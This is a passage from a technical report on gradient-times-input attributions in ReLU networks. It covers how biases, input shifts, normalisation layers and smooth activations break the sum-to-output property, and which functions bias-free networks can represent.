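If neuron 3 had stayed inactive, the biases of neurons 1 and 2 and of the output would have added −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5, making the output 7.5 and leaving the scores at 8 and −1. But neuron 3's bias of 3 activates it, which adds 8 to the output and (−4, 4) to the gradient. The first feature's score falls from 8 to 0 and the second's rises from −1 to 3, although neither the features nor their weights have changed.

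The size of the input decides how much the biases matter. The table follows the same network along the ray through x.

| Input | Output | Scores | Sum of scores | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/4 | 14 | −1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 14 |
| x | 15.5 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 10x | 70.5 | 80 and −10 | 70 | 0.5 |

At 10x, neuron 3 is inactive again, and the scores are exactly ten times those of the bias-free network. This follows from joint homogeneity, which we can rewrite as f(ax; b) = a·f(x; b/a). Multiplying the input by a is equivalent to dividing the biases by a and multiplying the output by a. As a grows, f(ax)/a approaches the output of the network with its biases set to zero. Unless that bias-free output is zero, the ratio of the sum of the scores to the output approaches 1.

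Inside a linear region the network is an affine function, and the bias share is that function's constant term. Geometrically, it is the output the local function would give at the origin if extended that far. For x this value is 12.5, but the true output f(0) is 14, because the line from x to the origin crosses into another region. The scores sum to f(x) − f(0) only when this value equals f(0), as it always does if the origin lies in the same region as x.

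### Feeding the biases from a constant input

A common trick replaces a network's biases with weights from an extra input that always equals 1. The weights from this input to the first layer are that layer's biases. Later layers have biases too, so the constant must reach them either through direct connections or through an extra ReLU neuron with weight 1, which outputs 1. The enlarged network is positively homogeneous of degree one, so its gradient-times-input scores sum to the output. The constant input's score is the biases' total contribution to the output.

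To prove the full-gradient decomposition, Srinivas and Fleuret use a separate constant input for every bias, so each bias gets its own score. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* combines the bias contributions into a single entry for each class. Its matrix has one row per class, with a column for each feature's gradient-times-input score and a last column for the combined bias contribution. Each row sums to that class's logit.

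In the example, let t be the value of the constant input. Near t = 1 the output is 3 + 12.5t, so the derivative is 12.5 and the score is 12.5 × 1. Setting t to 0 removes all the biases and gives an output of 7, not 3, because neuron 3 switches off once t falls below ⅓. The output therefore falls by 8.5, not 12.5. The bias share is an exact term in the sum, but it does not measure the effect of removing the biases. A feature's score has the same limitation.

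The bias share as a whole depends only on the function near x, since it equals f(x) minus the gradient dotted with x. Two networks with different architectures that compute the same function around an input have the same scores and the same bias share there, as long as neither has a neuron at its corner. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* proves this and gives an example that also shows what can go wrong. The expression

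ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1

equals x everywhere. At x = 3 its three biases have scores of −1, 0 and 1, whereas a network that just passes x along has no biases at all. Both networks have a bias share of zero, so the individual bias scores reflect how somebody wrote the function down, while their total does not.

At x = 1 both ReLUs receive zero, so even the total of the feature scores depends on the slope c that the software assigns to ReLU at zero. The feature's score is 2c and the bias share is 1 − 2c, so with the usual c = 0 the biases account for the whole output. The choice of c never changes the sum of feature and bias scores together, but it can change the sum of the feature scores alone, which can't happen in a bias-free network.

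### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section is an extreme case. At x = 2, its only feature has a score of 0, so the bias share is the entire output, 1. The outer bias has a score of 1, and the inner one has a score of 0 because its neuron is inactive.

Srinivas and Fleuret consider this a better answer than that of Integrated Gradients, which gives the feature a score of 1 but only relative to a baseline that the user has to choose. Their answer is exact and needs no baseline, but it doesn't explain why the output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. At x = 0 the outer bias also has a score of 1, but the inner bias has a score of −1. In the decomposition, the output rises because the inner bias's score goes from −1 to 0. That score changes because x becomes large enough to switch the neuron off, yet the feature's own score is zero at both inputs. To find out what the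 feature did to the output, a user has to compare two inputs, and the full-gradient decomposition describes only one.

### Why one score per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, because of biases, no attribution with one number per feature can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for piecewise linear functions in general. Weak dependence means that the attribution is the same for every input in a linear region and depends only on the weights and constant of the affine function there. Completeness means that f(x) can be recovered from the attribution and x together, by adding up scores or by any other fixed rule. This is a broader definition than the one used elsewhere in this report.

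The proof is by counting parameters. With D features, the affine function w·x + b in a region has D + 1 parameters, but the attribution has only D numbers, so two different affine functions must share an attribution. A rule that recovers the output from that attribution and x would have to return both w·x + b and w′·x + b′ at every x in the region. This is possible only if the two functions are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

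For instance, 3x + 2 and 3x + 5 both have gradient 3, so knowing the gradient and that x = 1 is not enough to tell whether the output is 5 or 8.

The counting step also requires the attribution to vary continuously with the parameters, an assumption the proof doesn't state. Without it, a contrived attribution could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits. Any attribution that someone would want to look at satisfies this assumption, so the gap matters little in practice.

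Without biases, the constant is zero in every region, so the affine function has only D parameters, and the gradient contains all of them. The gradient is constant within a region and its dot product with x is the output, so it has both properties. Srinivas and Fleuret list this case as an exception. They also note that a baseline in the same linear region as x removes the problem, since the constant cancels when we subtract one output from the other. Reporting D + 1 numbers also removes it, because the gradient and the bias share together have both properties for any ReLU network. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* accordingly notes that the impossibility result does not apply to its matrix with the extra column.

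Integrated Gradients is complete with respect to its baseline, so in general it cannot have weak dependence. In the worked example, the function around x is 3x₂ + 12.5. The first feature has no effect there, but Integrated Gradients gives it a score of −3 because the function depended on it earlier on the path from the baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero everywhere else. From a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They call it counter-intuitive that the ranking of the features reverses even though the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at both points. Their function has jumps that no ReLU network can reproduce, but the worked example shows that the effect doesn't depend on the jumps. Whether the reversal is a defect depends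 on the question, because someone who asks how the output got from its baseline value to its current one should expect the path to matter.

### Shifting the input

Biases can also enter through preprocessing. Image pipelines often subtract the average training image μ before the first layer. In terms of the raw pixels r, the first layer then computes

W(r − μ) + b = Wr + (b − Wμ).

Subtracting the mean μ from the input acts as a first-layer bias of −Wμ, even if the network itself has no biases. In a bias-free network, scores computed from the shifted input r − μ still sum to the output, but scores computed from the raw pixels r sum to the output plus the gradient dotted with μ.

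If the raw values are (5, 3) and the feature means are (3, 2), the bias-free network from the previous section receives the shifted input (2, 1) and outputs 7, with scores of 8 and −1. Multiplying the same gradient, (4, −1), by the raw values gives 20 and −3, which sum to 17 rather than the output of 7. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, another common step, doesn't cause this mismatch, because it divides the feature and multiplies the gradient by the same number.

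Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, use a constant input shift to criticise gradient-times-input. They add a constant vector m to every input and subtract w·m from the bias of every first-layer neuron with weights w. The new network gives the same outputs and gradients for the shifted inputs as the original network gives for the original inputs. They argue that the explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance. Gradient-times-input fails this requirement because each feature's score changes by mᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

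Kindermans and colleagues tested the effect of shifting the input on handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. One version took pixels between 0 and 1 and the other took pixels between −1 and 0, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. A pixel with value 0 can't receive a nonzero score, which rules out the black background in the first version and fully white strokes in the second, where the scores move to the background. They also built a shift m from a hand-drawn cat to produce the attribution they wanted for a particular digit. For any feature with a nonzero gradient, solving (xᵢ + mᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ = sᵢ for mᵢ gives the shift that produces a chosen score sᵢ.

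Integrated Gradients failed the same test with a baseline of zeros but passed it with a black image, one filled with the smallest pixel value in the data. A uniform shift changes the input and the black image equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The black image failed under a checkerboard-shaped shift, because the smallest value in the data no longer corresponded to the original background at every pixel. A baseline that receives exactly the same shift as the data would pass every such test. The experiments therefore show that the reference must be tied to the data rather than to the number zero, but they don't show that attributions relative to a reference are arbitrary.

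Homogeneity also depends on which pixel value the data preparation maps to zero. A network can be homogeneous of degree one in the shifted pixels or the raw pixels, but usually not both. The claim that the scores sum to the output therefore applies to the input the network actually receives.

### The link to layer-wise relevance propagation

The first section described how Shrikumar and colleagues reduced layer-wise relevance propagation to gradient-times-input. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns each neuron a share of the output, called its relevance. The basic rule divides this relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each added to the neuron's total.

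Ancona and colleagues derive the equivalence from a more general formula. They show that the basic rule gives each feature its value times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a neuron's output to its total replaces the derivative of its activation function. For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two methods agree. The equivalence requires the total to include the bias, and it is exact only in the limit as ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, goes to zero.

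In the worked example's table, neuron 3 has a relevance of 8 and a total of −2 + 1 + 3 = 2. Dividing 8 in the proportions −2, 1 and 3 gives the −8, 4 and 12 in the neuron's row. The −8 and 4 go to the features, while the 12 goes to the bias and is not passed any further. Relevance is therefore conserved only "up to the share absorbed by biases and stabilizers" (*Playing the network backward*, 2026). As ε goes to zero, the loss becomes exactly the bias share.

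If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the rule given by Kindermans and colleagues, the features receive all the relevance. In the worked example their scores become about 23.0 and −7.5, which sum to 15.5. This restores completeness but badly distorts the scores. The features together added −1 to neuron 3's total, which was positive only because of the bias. Dividing by −1 reverses the signs, so the first feature receives about 17 in relevance from this neuron even though it lowered the neuron's total by 2.

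Software packages can treat the bias differently without the user noticing. Koenen (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, compared two packages on a single neuron with weight 1, bias −0.25 and input 1. Both ran a variant of relevance propagation that treats positive and negative contributions separately, set to count only the positive ones. For the neuron's output of 0.75, innsight gave the input a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate gave it 1. Koenen suggests that innvestigate probably included the negative bias in the total of the positive contributions.

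### What to do with the bias share

The methods differ mainly in what they do with the 12.5 that the features' gradient-times-input scores leave over in the worked example.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 3 | omitted | 3 |
| Full-gradient decomposition | 0 | 3 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | −3 | 4.5 | no entry | 1.5 |
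| Relevance propagation, bias not in the denominator | 23.0 | −7.5 | divided among the features | 15.5 |

Attributions usually leave out the bias terms. *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts relevance propagation to a family of sequence models called Mamba, says its remaining failures of conservation come from biases, which it describes as typically impossible to attribute. Leaving out an output bias is reasonable, since it adds the same amount whatever the input. The case for leaving out hidden biases is weaker because the amount they add varies with the features. For example, the bias of neuron 3 adds 12 to the output at x and nothing at 10x. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise object that the biases in a deep network don't combine into one constant that a reader could ignore.

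Reporting the biases separately is exact, but a large network has too many to read one by one. In a convolutional network, they can be shown as maps of the image. A convolution adds the same bias at every position, and multiplying that bias by the derivative at each position gives a map. FullGrad, Srinivas and Fleuret's visualisation method, adds these maps to the gradient-times-input map. It first takes absolute values and rescales each map, so the final picture no longer sums to the output.

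Attributions measured from a baseline don't need a separate entry for the biases, but the biases still influence them. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input. In an affine layer, the bias appears in both and cancels. It still determines where each neuron switches on, and therefore how the change in output is divided among the features. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT's original rule gives −3 and 4.5 in the worked example, the same as Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues prove that the basic form of relevance propagation coincides with this version of DeepLIFT if the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero. For a ReLU network without biases, all of these methods therefore return the gradient-times-input scores.

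Sarpong and Commey stress that the full-gradient decomposition sums to f(x), while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT sum to the change in f from the baseline. Their survey also lists gradient-times-input as complete only when f is linear. That condition is too strict, because a ReLU network without biases is nonlinear and its scores still sum to the output.

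## Functions that a network without biases cannot represent

Removing the biases makes gradient-times-input scores sum to the output, but it also restricts what the network can compute. A ReLU network with biases can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, while one without biases can represent only functions that are positively homogeneous of degree one. How much this restriction matters depends on whether the right answer for a task changes when the whole input is scaled up or down.

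### Rays, cones and contrast

As proved earlier, the output of a bias-free ReLU network is zero at the origin, and along each ray from the origin it is proportional to the distance from the origin. The slope can differ between rays.

The linear regions of a network without biases also contain whole rays, like the wedge in the worked example. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, in such a network, the set of inputs on which the same neurons are active is a convex cone, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Biases allow bounded regions anywhere in the input space. Hanin and Rolnick show that setting a network's biases to zero never increases the number of regions.

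In a classifier without biases, multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network predicts the same class at every positive contrast, but the probabilities change. In the earlier example with logits of 7 and 5, the first class had a probability of 0.88. At a tenth of the contrast, the logits are 0.7 and 0.5, and the probability is 0.55. For an image of zeros, every logit is zero, so all classes are equally probable.

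### Discs and rings

A function that is 1 inside a disc centred at the origin and 0 outside it cannot be matched by a bias-free network, which always outputs 0 at the origin. The network's worst-case error is therefore at least 1, however deep or wide it is. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has a worst-case error of exactly 1, so no bias-free network can improve on it.

A network without biases also cannot classify points by whether they lie inside the disc. Its output would have to be positive inside and negative outside, but it has the same sign along each ray from the origin. If half the data on each ray lie inside the disc, at most half of the predictions can be right. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) illustrate this in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?* with a circular dataset that neither shallow nor deep bias-free networks can classify.

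A single bias at the output is enough for a network to separate a disc from its surroundings. The function 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is positive inside a diamond, and more neurons can round the diamond into a disc. But *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) shows that an output bias isn't enough for rings. In its counterexample, the distance r from the origin is uniform between 0 and 1. The label is positive for r below ¼, negative between ¼ and ¾, and positive again above ¾. With an output bias c, the network's output at distance r in the direction u is c + r·f(u), which changes sign at most once as r grows. The label changes twice, so the network must be wrong throughout at least one of the three segments. Each segment holds at least a quarter of the data, so the error rate is at least 25%. The paper states the result for one hidden layer (a layer between the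 input and the output layer) of any width. For plain ReLU, the argument uses only linearity along rays, so it holds at any depth.

The universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, therefore does not hold without biases. It holds again with the constant input from the previous section only because that input reintroduces biases.

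### Odd functions

Bias-free ReLU networks with one hidden layer are restricted further, because the only odd functions they can represent are linear. A function is odd if f(−x) = −f(x), as with x³.

The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If the hidden neurons have weight vectors wₕ and output weights vₕ, the network is f(x) = Σ vₕ ReLU(wₕ·x), and

f(x) − f(−x) = Σ vₕ [ReLU(wₕ·x) − ReLU(−wₕ·x)] = Σ vₕ (wₕ·x).

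The right side is linear in x whatever the weights are. If f is odd, the left side is 2f(x), so f is linear.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same result by writing ReLU(z) as ½z + ½|z|, which makes every such network the sum of a linear function and an even function (f(−x) = f(x)). Their proof also covers leaky ReLU. An earlier proof by Basri and colleagues used harmonic analysis and applied only to inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.

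In the bias-free worked example, Σ vₕwₕ = (0, 3). The output is 7 at (2, 1) and 4 at (−2, −1), a difference of 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions at the two inputs are also restricted. The scores are 8 and −1 at (2, 1), and 8 and −4 at (−2, −1). Each feature's two scores differ by its value at (2, 1) times its entry in (0, 3), so the first feature must have the same score at both inputs.

Training can make a ReLU network without biases linear. Zhang and colleagues consider datasets in which every input x with target y is paired with −x with target −y. They prove that a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer, starting from small weights, learns the same function on such data as a linear network, but half as fast. With a squared-error loss, it ends at the ordinary least-squares fit, even if the target is nonlinear. The proof assumes idealised starting weights, but in simulations with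 small random ones, the two networks' weights differed by less than 0.3% after rescaling. The trained network's gradient-times-input scores are the weight-times-value products of a linear model. Image datasets rarely pair inputs and targets this way, because a photograph and its negative show the same object and so have the same label.

### What depth changes

A second hidden layer removes the restriction on odd functions. Zhang and colleagues give the example

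g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)).

Replacing x with −x swaps the two terms, so g is odd. It is not linear, because g(2, 0) = 2 and g(0, 1) = 0, but g(2, 1) = 1.

Two hidden layers are in fact enough to approximate every continuous function of degree one. Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023), in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, give a proof that adapts earlier work by Tang and colleagues. Let s = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. By the universal approximation theorem, an ordinary network with biases and one hidden layer, W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, can approximate the target on the inputs where s = 1. Now multiply each bias by s:

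W₂ReLU(W₁x + s·b₁) + s·b₂.

A bias-free hidden layer can compute s, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The new network therefore has two hidden layers and no biases. It has degree one, so it approximates the target everywhere with an error at most proportional to the length of x. Bamberger and colleagues prove that one hidden layer is not enough for some functions of degree one, because any network with one hidden layer is off by more than 0.35 times the length of x at some input x.

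This construction is the constant-input trick with s in place of the constant 1. The term s·b₂ acts as an output bias, but gradient-times-input divides it among the features, adding b₂|xᵢ| to feature i's score. The scores still sum to the output, yet this part of each score depends only on the feature's absolute value. A network without biases can therefore contain substitutes for them, although the proof doesn't show that training produces any.

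Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network. One hidden layer is not enough. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, using the function max(0, x₁, x₂). Its corners lie on three half-lines that meet at the origin, while the corners of a network with one hidden layer always lie on complete lines.

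The result of Brunck and colleagues carries over to bias-free networks because of a fact stated in *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks via Lattice Polytopes* (2023). If a network with biases represents a function of degree one, setting all its biases to zero doesn't change the function. This follows from the identity f(ax; b) = a·f(x; b/a). If f has degree one, the left side also equals a·f(x; b), so dividing the biases by a doesn't change the function, and the biases approach zero as a grows. For example, the previous section's expression ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 equals x, and removing its biases gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x.

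A bias-free ReLU network with two hidden layers can thus represent every function that a deeper one can. The theorem doesn't limit the width, so a deeper network may still need far fewer neurons.

### Tasks where scale does not matter

The restriction is an advantage for some tasks. Bamberger and colleagues study how to recover a signal from a few linear measurements, as in accelerated medical scans. Doubling the signal doubles the measured values, so the ideal reconstruction is homogeneous of degree one. A bias-free network that is accurate for signals of norm one has the same relative accuracy for signals of any norm.

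Image classification may be similar. Zarka and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer, no hidden biases and the absolute value as activation function. These networks had error rates of 1.3% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The published rates for networks of similar size with biases are 1.6% and 25%. From this comparison, Zarka and colleagues conclude that image classes have more structure than their rings. The tested networks still add constants after the hidden layer, so they are not strictly homogeneous.

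Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, suggest that that structure might be what they call directionality, where each ray belongs to one class. They argue that each ray should, because changing an image's contrast moves it along a ray but rarely changes what it shows. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had biases, then multiplied the test images by various factors. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

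| Dataset | Network | No biases, any contrast | Biases, full contrast | Biases, ¼ contrast | Biases, 1/10 contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 88.27 | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 89.02 | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-18 | 67.33 | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet-50 | 73.82 | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 |

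At full contrast, the accuracy of the bias-free networks is within 0.3 percentage points of that of the networks with biases on three datasets and 1.6 points lower on ImageNet. The MNIST comparison is weak evidence because 88% accuracy is low for that dataset. The network of Kindermans and colleagues in the previous section reached 98.3%.

The collapse at low contrast is expected because, as an image fades, the output of a network with biases approaches its output for an image of zeros, which is the same for every image. At a ten-thousandth of the original contrast, all four networks with biases performed at or near chance. Training on faded images helped them, but only to about the level of the bias-free networks for contrast factors between 0.25 and 0.01, and they still did poorly below 0.01.

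Like the exact sum, the invariance applies only to the input the network receives after preprocessing. If preprocessing subtracts a mean image, darkening the original photograph can change the predicted class. Whether an input's direction is enough to classify it also depends on the task. Detecting underexposure requires information about scale, so a bias-free network would fail at it for the same reason that it fails on the disc.

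Geng and colleagues also guarantee that if two images activate the same neurons and receive the same class, every mixture of the two receives that class. They say that ordinary networks hardly ever offer such guarantees, but this one also holds for networks with biases. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in any ReLU network, the inputs that activate the same neurons form a convex region. Within that region, the difference between two logits is affine, so if it is positive at both ends of a segment, it is positive in between. Removing the biases only extends the guarantee to all positive multiples of the mixtures. Geng and colleagues easily found suitable pairs in networks of 30 neurons with about 30% accuracy, but found none in networks with more than 90% accuracy.

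### Small biases far from the origin

A network with small biases is nearly homogeneous at inputs far from the origin. For one hidden layer, this follows from a bound on what the biases can do. Adding a bias bₕ to a ReLU's input changes its output by at most |bₕ|, so all the biases together change the network's output by at most

C = Σ |vₕ||bₕ| + |c|,

where c is the output bias. The derivative of the output with respect to bₕ is either vₕ or 0, so the bias share is also at most C in size. In deeper networks, the same argument applied layer by layer gives a larger constant that also depends on the weights of later layers, but not on x.

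In the worked example with biases, C = 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 1 = 15.5, and the largest bias share in the previous section's table is 14. Because C doesn't depend on x, the bias share becomes a negligible fraction of the output far from the origin, except in directions where the bias-free output is zero.

The distance that counts as far depends on the size of the biases. Hanin and Rolnick plotted the regions of an untrained network whose biases had a standard deviation of 0.001, on a plane through the origin. Outside a small radius, every region extended to infinity and was approximately a cone. Networks commonly start training with biases of exactly zero, so they are exactly homogeneous at first. As the biases grow during training, the radius within which bounded regions occur also grows.

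## Normalisation layers, smooth activations and attention

Normalisation layers, smooth activation functions and attention can prevent gradient-times-input scores from summing to the output, just as biases can. Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use all three. We can calculate exactly how much each component adds to the gap between the output and the sum of the scores.

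### The residual of a single component

Suppose a component maps a vector u to h(u). The sum of the scores is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled, so the component's Euler residual is

r = h(u) − (rate of change of h(au) with respect to a, at a = 1).

The residual is zero if h has degree one and equals b if h is the affine map Wu + b. If h has degree zero, meaning that scaling u doesn't change h(u), the residual equals h(u).

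To combine the residuals, replace every component with its tangent at the given input, which is the affine function with the same value and the same derivatives there. This changes neither the network's output at x nor its gradient, and the constant term of each tangent is that component's residual. The new network has only affine parts, so the full-gradient decomposition applies, with the residuals in place of the biases:

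f(x) − Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ rⱼ · ∂f/∂hⱼ.

Here hⱼ is the output of component j and rⱼ is its residual. Srinivas and Fleuret extend their decomposition to general activation functions in this way and call the tangent's constant an implicit bias. Unlike a learned bias, it changes with the input. The terms on the right can cancel, so the scores can sum to the output by coincidence.

### Batch normalisation

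Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a convolutional network. During training, it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β. At inference, it uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, which are running averages from training. The layer is then affine:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)x + (β − γμ/σ).

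The layer's residual is the constant β − γμ/σ, which *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) gives as the layer's bias. For example, with γ = 1, μ = 3, σ = 2 and β = 0, an input of 5 gives an output of 1 but a gradient-times-input score of 2.5, so the residual is −1.5.

The offset β in this example is already zero, so setting the network's explicit biases to zero would not remove the constant. Doing so can even increase the constant's magnitude. If β were 2, the constant would be 0.5, and setting β to zero would change it to −1.5. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

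A convolution's bias is redundant if batch normalisation follows, because the bias shifts the mean by the same amount and subtracting the mean removes it. Many designers therefore omit the bias. A network whose convolutions have no biases can still add a constant in every channel through batch normalisation.

Making a network bias-free requires changing its normalisation layers too. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* removes the additive terms from both batch normalisation and the convolutions. To build a comparison network of degree one, *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) likewise removes any normalisation that adds a shift. The variance-only layer in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* is linear only at inference, when it divides by a stored standard deviation.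 In training, it divides by the standard deviation of the current batch.

That paper also tested the trained network D by comparing D(ay) with aD(y) for a noisy image y. The relative difference was exactly zero when a was a power of two, which computers can multiply by without rounding, and below 10⁻⁴ for other values such as 1.3 and 6.1. The paper recommends running this test on every trained network. The test is more reliable than reading the parameter list because it also detects constants that aren't labelled as biases.

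Geng and colleagues suggest dropping batch normalisation from small networks and replacing it in larger ones. They list instance normalisation as one replacement, which uses the mean and standard deviation of each image instead of stored averages. Scaling the image scales both, so the layer has degree zero, apart from a small constant in the denominator. The predicted class still doesn't depend on the contrast, as they want. But if every path through the network contains such a layer, the scores sum to about zero rather than to the output.

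### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Transformers usually normalise each token's vector by itself. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, or a patch of an image.) LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(ε + variance).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A learned gain and bias usually follow. *Large Language Models* (2026) defines RMSNorm as dividing by the root mean square of the entries, with no mean subtraction or bias.

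With ε = 0, both have degree zero (leaving aside LayerNorm's learned bias), because scaling x by a positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally. By Euler's identity with k = 0, the scores for any output of the layer then sum to zero.

For example, LayerNorm turns the vector (5, 2, −1), with mean 2 and variance 6, into (1.22, 0, −1.22). The gradient of the first output entry with respect to the original vector is (0.068, −0.136, 0.068). The gradient-times-input scores are therefore 0.34, −0.27 and −0.07, which sum to 0, although the entry itself is 1.22.

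Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact relation for any ε. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it preserves the sum, and only the division matters. If we scale the vector by a, the layer's output becomes

y(a) = a(x − mean) / √(ε + a²·variance).

Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives y multiplied by 1 − variance/(ε + variance). The sum of the scores before the layer is therefore

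ε/(ε + variance) × the sum of the scores after it.

The residual is the remaining fraction of the layer's output, variance/(ε + variance).

A typical value of ε is 10⁻⁵. If the variance is 1, the factor is about 0.00001, so scores that sum to 7 after the layer sum to 0.00007 before it. The factor is about 0.001 for a variance of 0.01, and it reaches one half only when the variance equals ε. Ali and colleagues call this loss a relevance collapse. Increasing ε would reduce the loss only by weakening the normalisation.

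For RMSNorm with ε = 0, the derivative also shows why the sum vanishes. The derivative matrix is

(1/RMS(x)) · (I − xxᵀ/|x|²),

where I is the identity matrix. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) uses this expression to study how gradients shrink during training. The matrix in the second bracket removes the component of a vector that points along x. Applied to x itself, it leaves nothing. RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere around the origin, and moving x directly away from the origin doesn't change its position on the sphere.

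The gradient is correct in these cases. The sum vanishes because the gradient includes how the standard deviation changes with the input, and that part of the gradient is important in training. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, trained networks that normalised as usual but treated the mean and standard deviation as constants when computing gradients. These networks did worse than ordinary LayerNorm without gain and bias on six of eight datasets, and their training diverged on English–German translation.

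Designers who need a network to be homogeneous of degree one must replace the normalisation layer. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, adding a single operation that isn't bias-free, such as LayerNorm, raises the relative difference between D(ay) and aD(y) from below 10⁻⁴ to about 0.9. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) replaces LayerNorm with division by the square root of the number of channels, followed by a learned gain. Neither factor depends on the input, so the replacement is linear.

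### Skip connections around a normalised branch

Many transformers apply the normalisation only inside a branch and add the result back to the unnormalised vector:

h(x) = x + g(RMSNorm(x)).

Here g can be any function, with or without biases. With ε = 0, RMSNorm(ax) equals RMSNorm(x), so scaling x changes only the first term. The gradient-times-input scores for any entry of h(x) therefore sum to that entry of x, which is the skip connection's contribution, and the sum omits everything the branch adds.

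Let x = (3, 4) and take the output

f(x) = x₁ + 10 × (first entry of RMSNorm(x)).

The root mean square of x is 3.54, so the normalised first entry is 0.849 and the output is 3 + 8.49 = 11.49. The gradient is (2.81, −1.36), which gives scores of 8.43 and −5.43. The scores sum to 3, which is the skip connection's contribution to the output.

The branch still affects the individual scores, which would be 3 and 0 without it. It adds 5.43 to the first and subtracts 5.43 from the second. The branch's first entry rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, and these effects cancel exactly when both features grow by the same percentage.

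This result holds for a single branch. The input to a second block is x₁ = x + g₁(RMSNorm(x)), where g₁ is the first branch. Scaling x moves x₁ in the direction of x, which is generally not the direction of x₁, so the second normalised branch's output changes and contributes to the attribution sum. That contribution does not equal the branch's output, so the sum matches neither the output of the skip connection alone nor that of the whole network.

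Transformers often apply one more normalisation before computing the logits. In the example, suppose the vector after the block is (11.49, 4) and the final output is the first entry of its RMSNorm, 1.34. Scaling x by a changes the vector to (3a + 8.49, 4a). As a increases, the second entry grows proportionally faster than the first, so the normalised first entry falls. The scores therefore sum to −0.11, which has the opposite sign to the output of 1.34.

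### Smooth activation functions

Several common activation functions replace ReLU's corner with a smooth curve. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Softplus is log(1 + eᶻ), and its derivative is the sigmoid, as *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (2025) notes. The older tanh function levels off at −1 and 1.

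For an activation function s, the residual is s(z) − z·s′(z). This is the height at which the tangent to the graph of s at z crosses the vertical axis. For ReLU, every tangent passes through the origin, so the residual is zero. In the table, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Activation | s(z) | Residual | s(1) | Residual at z = 1 | Largest size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
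| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | −z²φ(z) | 0.841 | −0.242 | 0.294, at z = ±1.41 |
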